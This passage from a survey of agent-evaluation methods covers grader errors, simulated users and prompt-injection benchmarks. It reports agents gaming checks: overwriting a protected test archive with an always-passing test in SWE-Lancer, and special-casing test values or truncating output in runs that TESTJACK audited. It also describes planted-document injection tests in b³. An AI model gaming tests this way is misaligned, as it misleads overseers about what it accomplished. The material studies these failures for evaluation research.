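| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |

GPT-5.2 has the lowest score of the four in the smallest environment and the highest in the two largest. With 75 runs per score, its lead over Claude could be due to chance, but its lead over DeepSeek and Kimi is too large to be.

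The tested model produces its own history here, so the researchers control the size of the environment but not the length of the context. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls stopped rising for most models even though there was more to find. In one run, the agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. The shop had more than 200 products, but the agent fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. This failure could not have occurred in a static long-context test, which would have put the whole catalogue in the model's context.

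Part of the decline comes from the set-up around the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 can read at most 130,000 tokens at once, and the software deleted the oldest text when a run exceeded that limit. When the models could write programs that called the tools and returned only the final result, DeepSeek's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 10.7% to 24.0% and GPT-5.2's from 38.7% to 49.3%.

The similarly named *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests every model on the same frozen logs, which range from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The paper describes this as testing through simulated "environment rollouts", but a rule-based program produces the rollouts by playing a guessing game. The program looks up candidates with a tool, guesses a hidden Pokémon and learns which of the guess's attributes match. The model under test reads the finished log and answers questions about it, such as which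 Pokémon fits all the clues.

Because its logs are frozen, AgentLongBench can control features that would vary from run to run in a live test. It can spread the same amount of text over hundreds of short turns or pack it into a few long tool results, and it can replace the Pokémon's names with codes so that a model can't rely on what it already knows. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68% of questions about the game's feedback correctly when the log had few long turns, and 47% when it had many short ones. On questions about the tool results, it did better with many short turns (36%) than with few long ones (25%). Difficulty therefore depends on more than the length of the log. But the tested model never chooses what to look up, so AgentLongBench can't detect an agent that stops after the first page.

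### Building on the agent's own code

In most coding benchmarks, the agent starts each task from code that people wrote. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent start from an empty folder and extend its own program. It contains 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds two more programming languages, then a new kind of search, and so on. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules into the whole program at the start will have a lot to rewrite later. At each checkpoint, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests, so its earlier work can affect it only through the files.

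No agent solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. The tests at each checkpoint include those from earlier ones, so one unrepaired mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. When only the new tests counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. Across all models, the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests, which cover the explicitly stated requirements, fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end.

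Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. Their measure of erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For a function $f$ with $L(f)$ lines and $C(f)$ independent paths through it,

$$m(f) = C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,C(f)>10} m(f)}{\sum_{f} m(f)}$$

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-written projects, and it rose over time in 53% of the human projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but each of those steps is a whole new feature, whereas a step in a human project is one recorded change, which may be tiny.

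The experiment can't establish that the agents failed later checkpoints because their own code had become so bad, since the later requirements may be harder. A tester could separate the two explanations by running the same checkpoints twice, once on the agent's code and once on a clean reference version. Orlanski and colleagues reject reference code because it removes the effects of the agent's early decisions, but comparing runs with and without those effects would measure them. They also cite *EvoClaw*, in which an agent's code carries over across 98 milestones and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

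A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid improved code quality but not correctness. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of checkpoints it passed under the strict measure also fell, from 29 to 18. Of the three models tested with this prompt, only GPT-5.4's code improved from the first checkpoint to the last.

### When the grader is wrong

In a static test with a known answer, grading is usually the easy part. In a live test, the designers have to write a check for outcomes they haven't seen, and the check can fail in two ways. If $J$ is the agent's true success rate and $\hat J$ the rate that the grader reports, then

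$$\hat J - J = \Pr(\text{passes without doing the task}) - \Pr(\text{does the task but fails})$$

Both errors are common. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular agent benchmarks with a list of questions they call the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The list covers whether only an agent with the relevant skill can succeed at the task (task validity) and whether a pass really means that the agent succeeded (outcome validity). Seven benchmarks had problems with the first and seven with the second. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some of the faults were large:

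- **τ-bench.** In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o (35%).
- **SWE-Lancer.** The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite its contents without the password. By substituting a test that always passes, it could score 100% without doing any work.
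- **KernelBench.** The tests varied the numbers given to a program but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. A re-examination of programs from an earlier project found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 points.
- **OSWorld.** Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. As a result, the score of one leading agent on those tasks was 28 points too low.

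The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are scores that an idle or cheating agent could get, though an honest agent's score might be nearly right. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures describe errors in grading real attempts. SWE-Lancer's flaw is specific to live tests, because an agent with access to files may be able to change the grader, while a model that only answers questions has no access to the answer key.

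Small grading errors can change a ranking when the best agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect repairs. This made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

### Auditing the runs that passed

Fixed tests may become less adequate as agents get better at satisfying them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, audited 4,487 coding runs that had passed their benchmarks' tests. The runs came from recent Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models. For each one, an agent based on GPT-5.5 does the following:

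1. It sets up three copies of the software: one with the tested model's changes, one with the reference solution and one with no changes.
2. It splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
3. It looks in the model's code for missed requirements and tricks, such as special handling of the values that appear in the tests.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test that the reference solution passes and the model's code fails.

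A second agent rejects any new test that demands something the task description doesn't require. If at least one test remains, the run counts as refuted. One refuted program was supposed to produce compressed data, but the official test checked only that the result was shorter than a baseline. The program cut the data off one byte short of the baseline, which satisfied the test but left a file that nobody could decompress.

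The audit overturned the passing grades of 1,545 runs, or 34.4% of those that had passed. This lowered the success rate across all runs from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
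| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

DeepSWE supplied 80% of the refuted runs, so it strongly affected the overall figure. Its designers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weak tests that benchmarks inherit from public projects, yet SWE-bench Verified, which uses inherited tests, did far better. DeepSWE's tasks may be harder to cover with tests because they are longer.

The corrected rates are also biased estimates of the true ones. The audit examines only passing runs, so it removes undeserved passes but can't restore correct solutions that the official tests rejected.

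How many runs count as wrong also depends on how strictly one reads the task description. A smaller version of the audit examines a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it refuted 64% of the passing runs, compared with 43% for the full audit, which confirmed only about half of the smaller audit's refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to descriptions that imply a requirement without stating it. They would blame the benchmark rather than the agent for such cases, but a user who expected the missing feature might disagree.

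### Live websites and resettable copies

OSWorld's broken tasks show why Zhu and colleagues advise testers to freeze a benchmark's environment at release. But a frozen copy can include only a few websites, and real users send agents to many different ones. For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) therefore built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated recorded solution. Pan's team had found only 12% to be impossible, but the 47% can include tasks that are still possible by a different route from the recorded one. Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. Scores from different years will then be comparable only if the replacements are equally hard and the websites used in the remaining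 tasks haven't become easier or harder to use.

A benchmark that uses live websites can still be easy. On WebVoyager, an older live benchmark, some developers had reported success rates of about 90%. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that only searches Google and opens one of the results, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of tasks on the newer Online-Mind2Web. When people graded six agents on Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%, and the other four completed between 28% and 31%.

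Human grading is slow, and a fixed check breaks when a page changes, so the team also built an automatic judge. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the important screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the judge agreed with people on about 86% of runs. With GPT-4o, agreement was slightly lower, at 84%, but the judge passed too many runs, giving Operator a success rate of 72% instead of 61%.

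Resettable environments have the opposite weakness, because an agent can pass them by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded successful runs by a strong model and wrote a script that replays the same clicks and keystrokes without ever looking at the screen:

| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
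|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Blind replay | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The script can beat the model because it needs only one success per task to copy. Suppose the model completes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the researchers record $k$ attempts at each of $N$ tasks. If the environment always responds in the same way, the script's expected success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

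If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a script made from five of its recorded attempts succeeds 83% of the time. OSWorld and MobileWorld respond to every action, but the script ignores the responses, so a high score on either benchmark doesn't prove that an agent used them. The experiment shows that memorised actions would be enough for a high score, but it doesn't show that current models rely on them.

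DigiWorld, which D'Oro and colleagues built, has 15 simulated phone apps and varies their data, appearance and opening screen. Software checks in advance that the task in each combination is possible, makes sense and isn't already complete. More than 3.2 million combinations pass. A tester can restore any of them exactly, so the variation doesn't make the test less repeatable. AndroidWorld provides some of this variation by randomizing task details.

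A script that taps fixed positions fails under this variation, but an agent could still have learned how to navigate these 15 apps, and that would help it less on an app it had never seen. Live websites test unfamiliar interfaces better, though even Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites that block automated visitors, and an agent in real use may well encounter such sites.

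## Simulated users and simulated tools

Phone apps and websites respond to an agent by themselves, but a customer-service agent also needs a customer who answers its questions. Using people for thousands of test conversations is slow and expensive, so testers usually have a second language model play the customer. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated customer cost about six cents per task. Testers who lack a working copy of the agent's tools can also have a language model make up the tools' results.

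### One conversation in τ-bench

τ-bench, released in 2024, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each comes with a database, a policy that the agent must follow and an instruction that only the simulated user reads. In one retail task, the customer wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, have any price difference paid to a gift card, and know how much money comes back. A run might go as follows:

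1. The simulated user reads the instruction and writes an opening message that asks for a change to an order.
2. The agent asks for an email address, then looks up the account and the order.
3. The simulated user asks for the cheapest desk lamp. The agent searches the catalogue and offers one, with the price difference.
4. The simulated user accepts and mentions the gift card. The agent calls a tool that changes the order in the database.
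5. The conversation ends. Software compares the database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the amount of the refund.

The agent passes only if both checks succeed. It learns what the customer wants entirely from the simulated user, so if that model omits the gift card, the agent may fail a task it handled sensibly.

In the formula for whole runs, the factor $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ now includes the messages of the simulated user, $\sigma$. The test therefore measures a property of the pair:

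$$J(\pi, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi,\sigma}}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

A company that wants to use the agent needs to know $J(\pi, \text{people})$, the agent's performance with human users. Researchers can estimate how much this differs from its performance with simulated users by keeping the agent $\pi$ fixed and changing who plays the user.

### The same agent with different simulated users

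*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks with seven simulated users. Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether each simulated user had followed its instructions, split into about six criteria per task.

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate | Conversations in which the user met every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
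| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The same agent's success rate varied by 15 points overall and by 30 points on the retail tasks, depending on which model simulated the user. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the overall rates for the other six simulated users were within 8 points of each other. Each task had only one run per user, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

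The simulated user broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the successful conversations, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. In one telecom task, the user opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. Giving information early hardly changed the success rate, but it saved the agent about one tool call on average in successful conversations. The agent can then pass without showing that it can find out what it needs to know. Users who departed from their goal were much rarer, but they lowered the success rate by 52 points.

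*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the user, or its training data may have included the tasks.

Some tests are less sensitive to the choice of user model. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where agents ask a simulated user for help with tasks in everyday apps, the standard deviation across user models was at most 2.2 points, compared with about 5 for Jain and Sandhu's seven users. A manual check of 312 simulated replies found only four that were wrong. One possible reason is that answering an agent's questions is easier than pursuing a goal through a whole conversation.

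### Simulated users compared with people

Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated user with people, who read the instruction and played the customer in a chat window. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States for all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent was GPT-5.2. Seshadri and colleagues used 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. Their participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups.

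In Zhou's study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the user, up to 77.8%. It was lower with four models trained specially to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

The errors in the other study go in both directions. Seshadri and colleagues had sorted the tasks into six levels by how many of five runs succeeded with the simulated user, and chose three tasks from each level. The average with the simulated user was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% for participants in the United States. They also averaged the size of the error over the levels. With $s_i$ for the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ for that level's share of the human conversations,

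$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|\,s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\,\big|$$

This came to 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where its success rate with the simulated user was 60%, its rate with people was only 39.0%.

The first of these differences comes partly from how the tasks were chosen. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks at the lowest level would have gone better if the same simulated user had tried again. Selection is less likely to explain the fall from 60% to 39%. The average over all the retail tasks was 68%, so tasks picked at 60% should score higher in new runs, if their scores change at all. But each level has only three tasks, which is very little evidence about where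 simulated users are too easy or too hard.

The simulated user also matched some groups of people better than others:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

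The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for the first American group, whose participants were White, and 11 points too high for the second, whose participants were Black. Among people aged 55 and over, the two groups were 19 points apart, though the smaller group had only 22 people. The overall difference between the groups remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI, but it may not come from dialect alone, because the groups also differed in race. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

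Simulated users also write differently from people. In Zhou's study, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite in about three times as many messages. When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed just those two items, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. When an agent in another conversation pointed out that a reservation was for a different trip from the one the customer had described, GPT-4o apologised and asked for three bags on that reservation anyway. A person in the same task kept repeating that the reservation was wrong.

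A simulated user can write more like a person and still produce less realistic results. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-5.1 was closer to people in style, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. Zhou and colleagues graded difficulty by the average over all their simulated users, which largely avoids the selection problem.

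Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and the user alone for 40%. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much effort on the agent's errors and too little on helping it cope with unclear or mistaken customers.

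Success with paid participants only approximates success with customers. Participants pursue a goal they have read on a sheet and can misread it, while real customers usually know what they want. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which an automatic judge found that the participant had played the role well. This removes careless participants, but it may also remove some of the confusion that a test with people is meant to include.

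The final check adds its own errors. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, though a customer who can't see the database may believe an agent that wrongly reports success. The answer key can also be wrong. According to *Benchmark*, a Princeton page on the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems in their grading or instructions. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the 2026 version, includes many corrections that outsiders proposed.

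### Giving the user a phone

Barres and colleagues had annotators look for mistakes by the simulated user in τ-bench's two domains and in a new one, telecom support. GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, such as asking for something that contradicted the user's goal.

| Domain | Conversations | Any user error | Critical user error |
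|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If a share $c$ of conversations contains a critical error, and these errors are equally likely on easy and hard tasks, the agent's success rate in the remaining conversations is the measured rate divided by $1-c$. GPT-4.1's score would rise from 74% to 84% on retail and from 56% to 64% on airline. This corrects for errors that lower the agent's score, but not for those that make its task easier.

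In the telecom domain, the simulated user has a simulated phone and 30 tools that read or change its state. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the user can look up the answer with a tool instead of inventing one. The test then checks the state of the phone, for instance whether mobile data works. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to this design. They had not yet tried it in the other two domains, so part of the improvement may come from the tasks. The difference in critical errors between retail and telecom (six against three) could also easily be due to chance.

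A simulated user that has a phone may not use it. In one of Jain and Sandhu's conversations, Gemma 26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. All seven of their simulated users followed instructions least often in telecom. The two findings are compatible because Jain and Sandhu counted every piece of information the user gave too early, which having a phone does not prevent.

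### Tools that exist only as text

Language models began to simulate tools as well in 2023, with ToolEmu, by Ruan, Dong and colleagues. The researchers wanted to find dangerous behaviour by agents, such as a payment to the wrong person, without building a banking system or risking real money. GPT-4 read a description of the tools and the record of the run, then wrote a plausible result for the latest call. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way would also be failures in the real world.

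The typical fault of such a simulator is returning results that contradict each other. Suppose the booking agent cancels a reservation and the simulator reports success. A real database would have deleted the reservation, but when the agent lists the customer's reservations twenty steps later, the simulator has to work out from the text of the run that this one should be missing. If the simulator lists it anyway, the agent may cancel it again or tell the customer that the cancellation failed. The AppWorld experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues showed that such errors can lower completion rates considerably.

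These errors are also hard to detect. Jain and Sandhu could tell that airplane mode was still on because the telecom phone keeps its own record. A text-only simulator has no record other than the text it has written.

Testers now often simulate only the user when they can build working tools. *T1-Bench* (2026) combines a simulated customer with programs that search and change a fixed set of data, so the same call in the same state always gets the same result. Barres and colleagues used language models to write the tools' code, a mock database and tests for both, then corrected the code by hand until it passed. Any mistakes the model makes are then in the code, where people can find and fix them before the test begins. A simulator may still be the only option for systems that nobody can rebuild exactly, as with the simulator OpenAI uses for Codex sessions.

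### Hints for failed code

A simulated user can also help the agent correct its work. Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, used 55 programming tasks, each divided into requirements that build on one another. In one task, the model has to load a collection of tweets, clean them, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. For $m$ requirements, the score is

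$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(r_j)\;\mathbb{1}\big[\text{all prerequisites of } r_j \text{ are met}\big]$$

where $g(r_j)$ is 1 if the code meets requirement $r_j$ and 0 otherwise. A model that fails to load the tweets scores zero out of five in a static test, even if the rest of its code is correct.

In the live version, a second model called the interviewer reads the reference solution, the submitted code and any error messages. It writes a short hint, the tested model revises its code, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed limit. With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, models corrected many of their failures from the static version. The hints also changed the models' ranking. o4-mini started poorly on some kinds of task but finished ahead of all the others. GPT-4.1-mini made poor use of hints when it was the model being tested.

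The gains depend heavily on the interviewer. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the hints, most models improved only slightly, although they could revise their code in the same way, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gains. Some hints came close to giving the answer away. One supplied the exact name of the dataset and the function to load it with, and all the models improved most on requirements about datasets and software set-up. A model that recovers after such a hint can use the missing information but might not have been able to find it.

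Whether a simulated user raises or lowers scores depends on the information it provides. Interviewers with the reference solution add information and raise scores. The user in the experiments by Laban and colleagues held back parts of the task and lowered scores, so neither difference measures the effect of conversation alone.

### Making simulated users more reliable

Telling the model to behave more like a person is the easiest remedy, but it has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, its calibration error fell by about 5 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by about 2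 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving GPT-4o a typical name and home city reduced the error for India by 8 points and increased it for Kenya by 9.

A more direct approach is to keep the simulated user to its task. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that half of the simulated user's errors in failed conversations were of one kind, which includes skipping a step or moving to a fallback option too early. Its method cut the number of failed workflows from 137 to 34 out of 500. But a simulated user who follows the script perfectly may be even less like a real customer. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) instead makes some users deliberately difficult, for example by having them wander off the subject and complain if the agent ignores the digression.

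In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) argue that simulated users should reproduce when and how agents fail with people. Their method turns a recorded conversation into instructions for playing the user in it. In tests against 483 human conversations on airline and retail tasks, it reproduced success rates and types of failure more faithfully than other ways of assigning personas. However, when the method imitates a particular person, it works from that person's finished conversation. Kantharuban and Mueller tried to filter out information about the task and its outcome but can't guarantee that none remains, so some of the agreement between these replays and the originals may come from clues about how the original conversations ended.

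Testing an agent with several simulated users shows how much its score depends on which model plays the user. Averaging the scores reduces the errors peculiar to each simulated user, but not errors they share, such as being too cooperative.

Testers can also measure the simulated user's errors and publish the figures. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, compared candidate models for the simulated user by error rate and chose GLM-5.2, which made the fewest errors with all three agents tested. It also checked that GLM-5.2 did not make fewer errors when the agent was also GLM-5.2. With one of the agents, 62.8% of conversations still contained a user error, and 23.9% contained one that affected the result. These figures depend on a language model as judge, and such judges miss errors. Jain and Sandhu found 54 telecom conversations in which the simulated user had failed to take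 a required action, and their judge had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Neither their study nor Seshadri's can show whether it does, because the people in each talked to only one agent. The ranking stays the same if a simulated user raises every agent's score by ten points, but it can change if the simulated user helps some agents more than others. This might happen when one agent is poor at asking for information that the simulated user volunteers anyway.

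## Comparing models that met different inputs

Two agents are hard to compare in a live test even if the simulated user and the grader make no errors, because after ten steps the agents' contexts may share little more than the task description. If one agent scores higher, the cause may be its model, the path its early choices led to, its scaffold or chance. A static test fixes the path and usually the scaffold, but in a live test the tester has to separate these causes in other ways.

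### When only one model reaches the hard tasks

In a hypothetical test of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, each task has five steps. Model A reaches step five in every task. Model B reaches it in all the easy tasks but only five of the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks passed, of those that reached step five | 48 of 50 (96%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Hard tasks passed, of those that reached step five | 22 of 50 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
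| All tasks passed, of those that reached step five | 70 of 100 (70%) | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| Tasks completed, out of 100 | 70 | 47 |

B's accuracy at step five is 15 points higher than A's, yet A completes 23 more tasks. A is also more accurate at step five on the easy tasks and on the hard tasks taken separately. B's average is higher only because 50 of the 55 tasks in which it attempts step five are easy. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

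Someone choosing an agent to do all 100 tasks needs to know how many each agent completed. B's 85% is the relevant figure for someone deciding how far to trust a result they already have from B. If step five is a payment, and a wrong payment costs far more than a task abandoned earlier, the number of failures at that step matters most, and B does better with 8 failures against 30.

None of these figures measures skill at step five alone. Let $v_A(h)$ be the chance that A passes step five from situation $h$, and let $d_A$ be the distribution of situations in which A arrives there, with $v_B$ and $d_B$ defined in the same way for B. The difference in accuracy then splits into two parts:

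$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d_A}[v_A]-\mathbb{E}_{d_B}[v_B]}_{-15\text{ points}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d_A}[v_A-v_B]}_{+5\text{ points}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d_A}[v_B]-\mathbb{E}_{d_B}[v_B]}_{-20\text{ points}}$$

The first part on the right compares the models in the same situations. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, B would pass 65%, five percentage points less than A. The second part is the benefit B gets from its easier mix of tasks.

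This correction is unreliable with real data. B's 40% on hard tasks comes from five attempts, so its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 77%. The five hard tasks in which B reached step five were probably also the easiest of the 50. To find out how B would do at that step in the other 45, a tester has to start it there.

### Models and complete systems

Zhu and colleagues, whose position paper contrasted BrowseComp with its fixed-collection version, argue that "LLM agent performance" is not a single quantity. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, with the same tools and budget, this is a model-level evaluation, and the four-point difference is evidence about the models within that set-up. If each ran in an agent that its developer had tuned for it, this is a system-level evaluation, and the difference is between two complete agents. A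 robustness evaluation tests whether either result holds under a planned change of conditions, such as a different budget.

On this view, before comparing scores, a tester should declare which components belong to the thing under comparison (the candidate boundary) and whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed or varies according to a plan (the condition policy). Any other difference between the runs, even a small one, confounds the comparison. For example, when a model writes a tool call in slightly the wrong format, one scaffold may repair it while another returns an error, and everything the model reads afterwards may then differ.

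Zhu and colleagues require matched conditions but not identical trajectories, so the path a model takes counts as part of its performance. In the example, A deserves credit for reaching step five in the hard tasks, and 70 against 47 is a fair comparison of how well the models do the whole job. The differing paths are a problem only if someone reads the 85% as a measure of skill at step five.

According to the paper, static benchmarks can test decisions based on a supplied history and prerequisites of agentic ability, such as following instructions, but claims about how an agent behaves once its own actions shape its input require a live test.

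Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared scaffold is not necessarily neutral. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each combination of scaffold and model. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 helped more than twice as much in the pi scaffold as in either of two others. The scaffold with the highest average also changed with the model, from OpenCode on GLM-5.3 Flash to pi on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, though the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data. A model's lead in one scaffold may therefore shrink or disappear in another.

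Published scores have often not allowed even a conditional comparison of models. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. It found earlier results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

### One frozen moment for 31 models

Fixed inputs are especially useful when the event of interest is rare or hard to reach. For example, a security test might measure how agents respond to a document that an attacker has planted. A live version of this test has the same selection problem, because a weak agent may give up before it opens the document and so appear secure.

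Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, avoid giving models different inputs by saving the context at the point where the model reads the attacker's text. They argue that an agent's run consists of separate calls to a model, which keeps no memory between calls, so each call's context contains all the information the model has about the run. A tester can therefore repeat one call exactly with a different model, without building the rest of the agent. Each saved case, which they call a threat snapshot, consists of the context, the place where the attack is inserted and a rule for scoring the model's output from 0 to 1.

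The b³ benchmark has ten agents, each with three levels of defence, for a total of 30 snapshots. It uses 210 attacks selected from about 194,000 that people had written in an online game. In each snapshot, all 31 models faced the same 21 attacks five times each, for a total of 3,150 trials per model. A model's average score measures its vulnerability, and resampling the trials gives a confidence interval.

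Because the inputs are the same, the researchers could run a model with and without written reasoning and attribute the difference in security to the reasoning. In a live test, reasoning would also have changed which documents the agent opened and how far it got. Reasoning made most models more secure, but not the smallest ones. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family.

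The vulnerability score covers only one factor in the risk that an agent poses:

$$\text{risk} = \Pr(\text{reaches the moment}) \times \Pr(\text{attack succeeds there}) \times \text{harm that follows}$$

If an attack in a snapshot succeeds against one model 20% of the time and against another 30% of the time, the first model is safer on that test. But if the first opens the planted document in 10% of its runs and the second in 5%, the attack succeeds in 2% of the first model's runs and 1.5% of the second's. Bazinska and colleagues say that snapshots can't measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document, and they leave how an attack spreads beyond one step to future work. They also did not measure usefulness, so a model's score would not drop if it refused legitimate requests too.

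Models can face unequal tests even when their inputs are identical. The researchers kept the attacks that worked best on average against seven models, which may put those seven at a disadvantage, though the overall ranking changed little when they varied the selection. The scores also measure different systems, because providers of closed models typically add their own filters, which are tested along with the model, while open models are tested alone.

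### Several continuations from one saved state

A tester can fix the starting state without fixing what comes after it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, do this with recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified:

1. Open a fresh copy of the software and repeat the agent's recorded commands up to step $t$.
2. After every command, check that the output and the changed files match the recording, and drop the run if they don't.
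3. Save the state, give the agent its own recorded messages and let it continue with the steps it has left.
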